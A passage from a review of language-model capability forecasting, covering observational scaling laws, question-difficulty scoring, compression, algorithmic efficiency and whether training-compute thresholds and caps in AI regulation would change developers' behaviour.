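Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to weaker models and predicting stronger ones. Their usual cut-off was the compute of Llama-2 7B, which left 47 models for fitting and 30 for testing. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. On the arithmetic tasks, many models below the cut-off already scored near 100%, so they lowered it to a quarter of its usual value. They also removed GSM8K from the inputs because it resembles the arithmetic being predicted.

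The components predicted the stronger models' scores on all four tasks much more accurately than training compute or model size did. In many cases, the fit predicted where scores would rise from near chance to high using only models slightly above chance. The margin of error was wider where few models were above chance, as on the Persian questions. For another emergent task, writing words in phonetic symbols, the prediction had roughly the right shape but missed the observed trend.

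The method also predicted how much chain-of-thought prompting helps on GSM8K. On the fitted curves, this prompting raises accuracy from about 6% to 17% for a model equivalent to Llama-2 7B, and from about 17% to 61% for one equivalent to Llama-2 70B. Because the benefit varies with scale, a single correction for prompting would be wrong at most scales.

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 to test them on models that didn't exist yet. By September they had 20 new models to test, from eight families, including Qwen2-72B and Llama-3.1-405B. The predictions held up well on the emergent tasks. They were somewhat off for GSM8K without chain-of-thought prompting, though still better than predictions from compute. This is stronger evidence than the earlier test because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit the new models.

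Llama-3.1-405B is an easier test than its size suggests, however. Its training took roughly 4 × 10^25 operations, and the fitted curves predict that a Llama-2 model trained with that much compute would score about 96% on unscrambling words and 90% on the Persian questions. These scores are near the top of an S-shaped curve, where a large error in estimated capability causes only a small error in the predicted score.

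There is less evidence on agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted the results of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection of agent tasks and of GPT-4 on another. When they held out a fifth of the models on the first collection, their method somewhat underestimated performance.

Raw compute did worse because it ignores family offsets. Each family's scores follow a line of a different height when plotted against compute, so a single curve through all the points describes no family well. Pooling tasks can hide some of this. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, compute alone predicted the average score reasonably well but still predicted Phi's score poorly. Using compute within one family avoids the problem but leaves few models to fit. Ruan and colleagues found that a fit typically needed at least five models, and even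 then the Qwen1.5 and OPT families each gave an accurate prediction on one task and a poor one on another.

The comparison also favours the components because they include information about the model being predicted. To predict how well Llama-3.1-405B would unscramble words, Ruan and colleagues first needed its scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and the other benchmarks. Someone planning a new training run knows how much compute it will use but doesn't have those scores. Ruan and colleagues later added a note to their paper clarifying that the predictions rest on benchmark scores, not training compute. The results show that one score can predict another across families, which helps anyone who wants to know whether a finished model will succeed on a new test, but they don't show that a family's scores can be forecast before anyone has trained a model in it.

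### How many dimensions capability has

The method assumes that a few numbers describe everything benchmarks measure. Three components explain 97% of the variation, but this is limited evidence for the assumption because there were only eight benchmarks. The models also range from Pythia 70M to Llama-3 70B, which was trained with about 48,000 times as much compute. Any two skills that improve with scale will be strongly correlated over such a range, even if they have little else in common.

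Among models with equal compute, the correlation between benchmark scores can disappear. In the table of six models, those with higher MMLU scores tend to have lower HumanEval scores. Two of the six specialise in code, so the sample isn't representative, but a single scale would mislead a forecaster in cases like these. It would also mislead a forecaster about Phi-2, which used about a quarter of Llama-2 7B's compute. Phi-2 scored higher on MMLU (58% against 44%) but lower on XWinograd (53% against 75%), where guessing gives 50%.

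Ruan and colleagues partly address this by using three components, since a code model can be high on one and low on another. But some of the fitted weights are hard to interpret as skills. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, the largest weight is 34.3, for XWinograd, and the next largest is 20.4, for HumanEval. Skill with pronouns in several languages is unlikely to help with subtraction. The models that did well on XWinograd probably differed in some other way that mattered for arithmetic. Such a formula can predict well for models like those in the sample but fail for models trained with a new recipe, if that correlation no longer holds.

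The sample also depends on what developers choose to release. They try many recipes and mostly release the ones that do well on popular benchmarks. If they reject recipes that produce models strong in some areas and weak in others, the released models will look more alike than models from the full range of recipes, and capability will appear to have fewer dimensions than it does.

The components can also be distorted when test questions leak into the training text (contamination). A model that has memorised MMLU questions gets a higher first component, so the method predicts better results on everything else. Ruan and colleagues say they did not account for this. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example, a fine-tuned version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 that scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard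 and 48% on the hardest MATH problems. The next best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate why, but the model's name contains "Benchmaxx", slang for tuning a model to do well on benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues also extracted components from the scores of post-trained models on six newer benchmarks. The first three explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute. On the other two, the best models scored about the same at every scale. Ruan and colleagues had found that the second and third components generally rose with compute within a family, although less regularly. Both findings can hold if scores on these components depend mostly on a family's training recipe, but the two studies also used different benchmarks and models. In either case, compute is a much better guide to general capability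 than to a particular specialisation.

### Scoring models by question difficulty

A benchmark score treats all questions alike. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, instead use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together:

probability of a correct answer = σ(d × (θ − z))

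In this formula, θ is the model's ability (not the slope above), z is the question's difficulty, and d is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With d = 1, raising ability from 0 to 1 increases the chance of success from 73% to 88% on an easy question (z = −1) and from 12% to 27% on a hard one (z = 2).

Truong and colleagues found that ability rises linearly with log compute, as Ruan and colleagues' components do. Each recipe has its own slope and constant, but the question difficulties are the same for all recipes. Truong and colleagues used 37,682 questions from 10 benchmarks and models of 4 million to 1 billion parameters that Magnusson and colleagues had trained on 25 data mixes. They estimated the difficulties from the models trained on five of the mixes. For the other 20, they estimated ability from only 50 questions per benchmark. They then fitted lines to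 the smaller models' abilities and predicted which mix in each pair would give the better 1-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmarks | Result compared with the usual two-stage forecast |
|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU | About as accurate as its best version |
| CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SocialIQA | More accurate |
| BoolQ, HellaSwag, WinoGrande | No useful trend found |

On the last three benchmarks, nearly all questions are about equally hard, so the answers give little information about small differences in ability. HellaSwag accuracy rises smoothly with scale, as Du and colleagues and TII found, but it may still rank recipes poorly, because the difference between two data mixes at one size can be too small to distinguish from noise even when the difference between a small model and a large one is obvious.

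Truong and colleagues also estimated each model's ability from the easier half of a benchmark and predicted its results on the harder half. They predicted ARC-Challenge results from ARC-Easy as well. The predictions were generally close, so models seem to rank consistently on these questions across difficulty levels within one subject.

This supports a weaker claim than the one Ruan and colleagues make. Truong and colleagues transfer ability estimates between tests that measure the same thing, and they leave a single ability shared across benchmarks to future work. They also need earlier models' answers to estimate question difficulty, so they can't apply the method to a benchmark that no model has taken. Training a model on code-heavy data would be a good test of whether difficulty is a property of the question, because a question about a program may be hard for a web-trained model and easy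 for a code-trained one.

### Loss on shared text

Researchers can compare model families without relying on benchmarks by measuring every model's loss on the same text, which amounts to testing how well the models compress it. Arithmetic coding can store a text in about −log2 p bits, where p is the probability that the model gives to the whole text. Since a byte is 8 bits, a model with a loss of 0.8 bits per byte can compress a text to a tenth of its original size. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the link between prediction and compression to Claude Shannon's work in 1948, and mentions the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress Wikipedia, as an attempt to measure intelligence through compression.

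Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared about 30 public models from different organisations and found that average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as compression improved. If that held generally, comparing models by their loss on the same text would remove most of the offset between families, and a single curve would relate loss to benchmark score for every training recipe.

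*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) found a logarithmic relationship between compression and programming ability, not the linear one reported earlier. It tested a range of open code models on programming tasks in several languages and measured how well they compressed GitHub code they had not seen. Before testing, each model got light training meant to let base models show their ability on equal terms. On a logarithmic curve, equal percentage cuts in bits per character bring equal gains, so going from 0.8 to 0.4 helps as much as going from 0.4 to 0.2. A straight line fitted to the first improvement would predict only half the gain from the second. Over a narrow range the two shapes look alike, which may be why a straight line fitted the earlier data.

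The choice of shared text also affects the comparison. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measured the compression rates of 80 models on 14 categories of text and fitted them to the models' parameter counts P:

compression rate = a × P^b + c

The fit explained 91.5% of the variation, so size alone accounts for most of the difference between families in how well they compress text. But size helped more on code, where the exponent b was −0.317, than on English fiction, where it was −0.146. With these exponents, a model with ten times the parameters removes about 52% of the reducible part of the compression rate on code and about 29% on fiction. A large and a small model from different families can therefore rank differently on code than on fiction.

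The fit had a typical error of 0.29 percentage points of the compression rate. This is about 0.02 bits per byte, or very roughly 0.07 nats per token of English, which is a fifth of the drop in loss that Yano and colleagues got from eleven times the compute. Llama-2 7B and Yi 6B are nearly the same size, so a gap as large as the 20 points between them on MMLU would be surprising if compression were all that mattered. This is only indirect evidence that average loss doesn't explain part of the offset, because *Uncheatable Eval* relates compression to size and not to benchmark scores.

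Brandfonbrener and colleagues found a separate curve for each corpus, which is more direct evidence. Their finding is compatible with Huang and colleagues' result. Across models of very different strength, the differences in compression are so large that the offsets between corpora look like scatter around a common line, but between two models of similar strength, the offsets can determine which one scores higher.

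Compression may be more useful for describing a family than for predicting its scores. *Information Capacity* (2025) divides a model's compression performance by the compute needed to run it. This ratio stays about the same across model sizes within a family, so researchers can use it to compare families or to predict how well another size in the same family will compress text. It is similar to a family offset, but is based on the compute needed to run a model instead of the compute used to train it.

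### How offsets change over time

Offsets between families can shift as developers learn better methods, because new families tend to reach a given capability with less training. Zhang and colleagues looked for this drift by estimating what the best models achieve at each amount of compute. Using about 5,000 existing evaluations of open models and 2,400 new ones, they plotted each model's score after post-training against the pretraining compute of its base model. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below. This curve is less sensitive than a record score to one contaminated model or one lucky run.

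| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 operations | Change between periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Obeying instructions about format | 83% | Some early rise |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed difficult tasks | 70% | Little |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 56% | Little |
| MATH, level 5 | The hardest competition problems in the set | 54% | Clear rise |
| MuSR | Reasoning over long stories | 54% | Little |
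| GPQA | PhD-level science questions | 42% | Little |

To test the curve's stability, Zhang and colleagues split the models into four periods, up to March 2025, and applied the curve from each period to the next. On the four benchmarks with little change, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This test is fairly lenient, because it allows up to 4% of new models above the curve instead of 2%, and the later periods were only three months long. Including compute improved the forecasts modestly. The S-shaped curve was off by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a baseline that ignored compute and used one constant per benchmark.

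The newly evaluated models, released up to March 2026, are a better test of whether the earlier boundaries hold over time. Most still fell below those boundaries, and the main exceptions were on MATH. The MATH boundary had risen mostly for models with high pretraining compute, and hardly at all for those with little. A single multiplier for mathematical progress would therefore overstate the gain for small runs and understate it for large ones.

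Zhang and colleagues also estimated that the best scores of 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest releases in their data. Some of this rise came from extra compute rather than better methods, because models of similar size have used more and more training compute. For example, Meta trained LLaMA 13B on 1 trillion tokens and the smaller Llama-3 8B on 15 trillion.

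The best post-trained models improve more steadily with compute than base models do. Larger base models often score below smaller ones from other families. For example, Falcon-180B used 4.5 times the compute of Llama-2 70B and got about the same MMLU score, just under 70%. Zhang and colleagues argue that compute predicts a model's potential better than its raw score. Part of the contrast between post-trained and base models may come from the method, because a curve near the top of the scores leaves out weak families and is constructed never to fall as compute rises. Among closed models from the leading developers, scores on GPQA Diamond rose with compute, but scores on hard MATH problems and a mock version of AIME showed no pattern.

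Zhang and colleagues estimate what a given amount of compute can achieve. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency measure the same drift by how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sets of text to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That rate cuts the compute needed by a factor of 8 over two years, and the ends of the interval give factors of about 28 and 3.

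Even a precise version of this figure would describe only the first link, from compute to pretraining loss. It would leave out any gains from post-training, and gains from a better data mix that raised exam scores without lowering the loss on the two sets of text. It would also include reductions in that loss that didn't improve any benchmark score.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) estimates algorithmic efficiency from benchmark scores instead. It puts models and benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty, much as item response theory does, so that it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Its estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. They depend on which benchmarks are included, because a single scale averages over kinds of progress that Zhang and colleagues found moving at very different speeds.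 If developers made rapid progress in mathematics and little in general knowledge, a collection weighted toward mathematics tests would show a much faster fall in the compute needed than one made up mostly of general-knowledge exams.

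## What a limit on training compute changes

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency, such as Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time, come from years when developers could buy as much compute as they could afford. Lucas warned that such estimates describe people's decisions as well as technology, so they can fail once a rule changes those decisions. How badly they would fail depends on how strict the rule is and which of the four links developers can change.

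### Reporting thresholds and outright caps

The European Union, California and New York place extra duties on developers whose models pass a compute threshold, but they don't forbid large training runs. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), a general-purpose model with "high impact capabilities" poses systemic risk, and regulators presume that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on criteria that include the number of parameters, the quality of the training data and the number of users (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

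The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
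| Does post-training count? | Yes, and so does generating synthetic data | Yes, including reinforcement learning | Yes, including reinforcement learning |
| Other criteria | Capability tests, or designation by the Commission | Annual revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Annual revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Updating the threshold | The Commission can change it | A state department makes yearly recommendations, the first due by January 2027 | The supervising office can recommend changes from 2028 |

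Developers in the EU can contest the presumption of systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). California lawmakers considered letting the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer but chose yearly recommendations instead, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

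Counting post-training compute toward a limit can make little difference, because post-training can take so little. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took only a few per cent as much compute as pretraining its base model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the EU's guidelines normally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the model's legal provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. By that rule of thumb, a company could give an open base model the same reinforcement learning as R1-Zero without taking on a provider's duties.

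Some researchers and campaigners want much stricter limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would prohibit training above a set amount of compute. Miotti and Aguirre each set the limit at 10^27 operations, Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10^25, and Scher at 10^24, with a separate cap of 10^23 on post-training. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used three times as much compute as Scher's main cap would allow, and R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used roughly as much as the post-training cap would allow.

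A threshold that triggers paperwork gives developers little reason to change how they train. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million. A company that expects to profit from such a model is unlikely to train a smaller one just to avoid publishing a safety framework, and California's maximum fine for failing to publish one is $1 million per violation. Current laws have probably had little effect on training methods, but a cap that forbade such runs would force developers to look for substitutes for compute.

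### What developers could change at each link

Under a cap, developers could still change their training recipe, for example the ratio of tokens to parameters. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, about 95 times the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues found best for loss. Their scaling law predicts a loss about 0.26 nats above the floor for Llama-3-8B, and about 0.24 nats above it for a 77-billion-parameter model trained with the same 7.2 × 10^23 operations at 20 tokens per parameter.

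That improvement is equivalent to using about 1.7 times the training compute. A developer could make it only once, and the larger model would cost about ten times as much to run per token. Developers who had already trained at the best ratio would gain nothing. Lasting improvements in the pretraining loss reached with a given amount of compute have to come from research on better architectures and optimisers.

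Developers have more room to change how pretraining loss relates to downstream loss, because this relationship depends on the data mix. A cap would also let them be more selective about text. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^24 operations are enough to train on about 1.8 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of the text Meta used for Llama-3-8B. A capped developer with a corpus as large as Meta's could keep only the best eighth of it. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) cites a large body of work in which removing duplicates and discarding poor text made up for having fewer parameters.

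Improving everything at once by changing the data is much harder. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the data mix affected programming scores far more than MMLU scores, and CodeLlama improved at programming but did worse on MMLU. A cap on each model's compute would therefore favour specialised models, since a developer could train one for code and another for biology, each below the cap.

The relationship between downstream loss and score depends mostly on the test. Held and colleagues' curve also fitted other developers' models, which suggests that developers have little influence over this relationship in multiple-choice tests. Developers can still raise scores by using more compute for each answer. No existing threshold imposes a duty based on that compute, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

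*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that gains from extra compute at answer time tend to level off until researchers find ways past the plateau, so a model of GPT-4's level might gain little from 100,000 times the usual amount. A cap on training compute would give developers a stronger reason to do that research.

A developer under a compute cap could probably gain most from post-training, since R1-Zero's score on competition mathematics rose fivefold for a few per cent more compute. But reinforcement learning works only on problems that the base model sometimes solves, and in DeepSeek's experiments the smaller base model gained fewer points. A developer limited to a small base model could get around this by training on a stronger model's answers, if someone outside the cap had built such a model. New York's original definition covered models trained this way, according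 to the National Law Review, but the amended text doesn't mention them.

### Why a cap might speed up efficiency gains

The argument that a compute cap would change the relationship between compute and capability has four premises:

1. A cap makes training compute scarce, while developers can still buy data work, engineering and post-training.
2. Developers move money and staff from compute to these substitutes.
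3. The extra work improves recipes and post-training, so developers get more capability from each operation.
4. Past estimates of efficiency gains come from developers who had less reason to invest in substitutes, because they could also buy more compute.

If all four are true, the offset between new and old model families would grow faster under a cap than past data imply.

As an invented example, suppose a developer has $100 million to divide between compute and engineering, and engineering multiplies the value of the compute by engineering spending, in millions of dollars, raised to the power 0.3. The best split is about $77 million for compute and $23 million for engineering, which gives a multiplier of 2.6 and a total equivalent to $197 million of compute.

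Now suppose a regulator caps compute at $10 million, and the developer spends the other $90 million on engineering. The multiplier rises to 3.9, so the total is $39 million. An analyst who measured the multiplier before the cap and assumed it would stay at 2.6 would have predicted $26 million. The actual total is 1.5 times that prediction, but only about a fifth of what it would have been without the cap.

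The result depends on the exponent of 0.3, which nobody has measured for AI development. The premise that developers move spending towards whatever gives the best return has better support, if Epoch AI is right that OpenAI put GPT-5's extra effort into post-training instead of a larger pretraining run. But OpenAI was free to buy more compute at the time, so its choice doesn't show how strongly developers would respond to a cap.

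### Why the effect might be small

Unrestricted developers already want to save compute. Halving the compute needed for a $70 million run saves $35 million, or lets the developer train a better model for the same price. If a capped developer finds a method that needs less compute, an unrestricted rival can usually copy it and combine it with more compute. The gap may not close, even if both become more efficient.

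This objection weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. An unrestricted developer stops investing in data work when another dollar of compute would help more. A capped developer can't buy more training compute, so it keeps investing in data work, although with diminishing returns, as in the invented example. The objection is strongest for methods that are already worth using at every scale, because unrestricted developers will have found most of those.

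Efficiency research also needs compute. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 models to compare six corpora, and Epoch AI thinks that trial runs made GPT-5 more expensive to develop than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training was smaller. A cap on the size of single runs would not restrict most of these experiments. Lourie and colleagues, for example, compared designs using only very small runs.

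A limit on chips or on total computing capacity would be more likely to slow research. Miotti and Aguirre propose limits on the speed of computing clusters as well as on training runs. Scher would require licensing or monitoring for more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and for any run above 10^22 operations. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their scaling law with runs below that size, but they tested whether it extrapolates with larger runs that the rule would restrict.

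With a fixed recipe, a developer that trains with a tenth of the compute still gets a worse model. A cap would therefore reduce what developers subject to it could build at first. Better methods would gradually erode that effect, though people disagree about how quickly.

### A fixed threshold after two years

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which is close to the 2.8-fold yearly fall in Ho and colleagues' estimate for loss. A capability that takes 10^25 operations today would take a ninth as much in two years:

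10^25 / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^24

A threshold that stayed at 10^25 would then miss models as capable as the ones it was written to cover. Regulators would have to lower it to 1.1 × 10^24 to include them.

A lower threshold would also cover many more developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, so a ninth of that compute would cost about $800,000. They cite a finding that machine-learning chips' performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, which would cut the cost to about $400,000 in that time. Many universities and small companies could pay that. Even without a lower threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 of them will exceed 10^26.

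The threefold rate may not hold under a cap. Training compute grew about fourfold a year from 2010, according to Heim and Koessler, and methods improved over the same years. If larger compute budgets made possible the experiments that produced better methods, progress would slow once budgets stopped growing. It would speed up if a cap moved engineers and money into efficiency work. The table shows the result if the rate, on a logarithmic scale, were 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times as fast.

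| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute needed after two years for what took 10^25 operations |
|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (half as fast) | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold (unchanged) | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 5.2-fold (half as fast again) | 3.7 × 10^23 |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of nine, almost the same range as Ho and colleagues' confidence interval. More historical data would narrow their interval but not the range of these figures, because it would not show how developers respond to a rule they have never faced.

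Some methods may also depend on earlier large runs. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, for example, relied on a strong base model. If every developer had been capped at 10^24, the best base models would have been weaker, and reasoning training might have looked less promising when researchers first tried it. Nobody knows how much of the past rate came from such discoveries.

### The case for thresholds and the case against

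Heim and Koessler think training compute is the best metric for deciding which models regulators should look at first. Developers can calculate it before a run starts, and it costs little to measure. Cloud companies can check it without seeing a developer's data or design. Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small companies. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, because it correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They therefore want regulators to use it only as an initial filter, and to decide which safety measures a model needs only after it has been tested.

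Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade because compute directly determines capability "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", so a developer who uses less compute gets a less capable model. That is true, but developers choose the architecture and the algorithm, and the Lucas critique is about those choices. They answer that better algorithms are gradual natural progress, not an attempt at evasion. This is a reasonable answer for a filter, which developers have little reason to evade. Under a strict cap, however, developers would work on efficiency in order to get around the limit.

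Hooker argues that compute thresholds, as governments now use them, are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She says that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations as its threshold. She also warns that the rules don't specify how to count operations, so developers could lower the official count without making their models less capable. Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, a company that develops language models, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* presents her case to policymakers.

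Her most striking evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon-180B, and Aya 23 8B easily outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. But she compares parameters, and thresholds are set in training compute. Although Llama-3 8B has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, Meta trained it on so much text that it used about a fifth of Falcon's compute. The family offset in this example is still large, but much smaller than the model sizes suggest.

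Both sides understate how mixed the evidence on prediction is. A careful forecaster can predict loss for a fixed training recipe, and sometimes scores too, but only by starting from models trained with that recipe. This supports Hooker's doubt that one compute threshold can mark a level of capability for every developer. It doesn't undermine the use of compute as a filter, which only needs to catch most of the models worth testing.

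The largest changes since both papers appeared have been in post-training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. They argued that scaling laws describe only pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and that downstream companies fine-tune models too often for anyone to keep measuring the compute. The EU, California and New York all chose to count fine-tuning compute anyway. The argument that fine-tuning adds little will weaken if post-training compute keeps growing much faster than pretraining compute.

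Heim and Koessler also thought post-training was unlikely to let a model match others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute, but they suggested that regulators could add a safety margin of about a factor of ten. Epoch AI later estimated that the typical gain from reasoning training was also about tenfold. Gains of that kind would already have used up a tenfold margin set in 2024 if measured by mathematics and science tests, but much less of it if measured by tests of general knowledge.

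Both papers discuss thresholds that adjust automatically. Hooker proposes setting the threshold each year at a percentile of the models released, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at the compute of the largest model so far, or at a tenth of that. Either threshold would follow the frontier rather than a fixed level of capability. If a cap limited every developer to smaller training runs, a percentile threshold would fall even if their models had not become less capable.

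Heim and Koessler give reasons both to lower and to raise a fixed threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but they also bring more small developers within its scope, which is a reason to raise it. They add that the threshold need not fall as fast as algorithms improve, because society may get better at handling models of a given capability. In the EU, the pressure has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision combined with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change by April 2026.

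More recent work focuses on ways around thresholds. *Beyond Training* reviews four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an already trained model, and using more compute at answer time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also discusses distillation, which can produce a comparable model with much less compute. These methods already work without a cap, so they are evidence that substitutes exist, but not of how much faster developers would improve them under a cap.

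### How to tell whether a cap changed anything

Suppose that before a cap, the capped developers' models needed as much compute as everyone else's to reach the same score, and that two years later they needed half as much. It would be tempting to conclude that the cap had pushed these developers to find better methods. But the same result could have other causes:

- They trained their models on answers from stronger models that unrestricted developers had made.
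- They tried more recipes and released only the best results.
- They undercounted their compute, which a cap gives them a reason to do.
- They were already becoming more efficient faster than others and would have continued without the cap.

Each released model gives one score and one estimate of compute, and all of these explanations fit such data. Adding more released models wouldn't help, because developers choose the recipe, the size of the run and whether to release the result. The observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues have the same limitation, since they can't explain why one model family is ahead of another.

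Comparing capped developers with unrestricted ones could also hide a real effect of the cap. If capped developers publish better methods and unrestricted developers adopt them, both groups improve and the gap between them stays the same, even though the cap has sped up progress for everyone.

Researchers would get much better evidence by training new models with each developer's recipes from before and after the cap. They would train models with both recipes at the same several amounts of compute, and test them all on the same held-out text and benchmarks. The difference in results between the two recipes would then reflect improvement in the recipe, rather than a difference in scale or luck with a single run. Doing the same for uncapped developers would show how much recipes had improved without a cap. Researchers would also have to count the compute of any other model that supplied training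 text, and either give every model the same post-training or test the base models separately.

At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^22 operations costs about $7,000, so a university could afford a series of them. Runs of this size might not show improvements that appear only in larger models, and the curves for different model families can differ in slope as well as in height. A larger obstacle is that developers keep their recipes secret. The transparency reports that California requires cover a model's release date, languages, intended uses and risk assessments, but not its training compute or data.

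Spending records would help test the premise that developers move money and staff to substitutes for training compute. Regulators would need to know what each developer spent on training runs, experiments, data work and engineers before and after the cap. If spending on data work and engineering rose only at capped developers, that would be good evidence that the cap had changed their behaviour. Retraining would then show whether the extra spending had produced better recipes.

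No cap exists to study, but researchers could look for cases in which a developer's compute fell for reasons unrelated to its research, such as a late chip delivery or a delayed data centre. The closest thing to a large-scale test is the American export controls that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. But these limit the chips a company can buy, not the size of any single run, and Chinese developers can learn from models trained elsewhere. DeepSeek also trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier reasoning model, so V3's improvement came from more than one source. A worldwide cap would leave no unrestricted developers to learn from or compare with.
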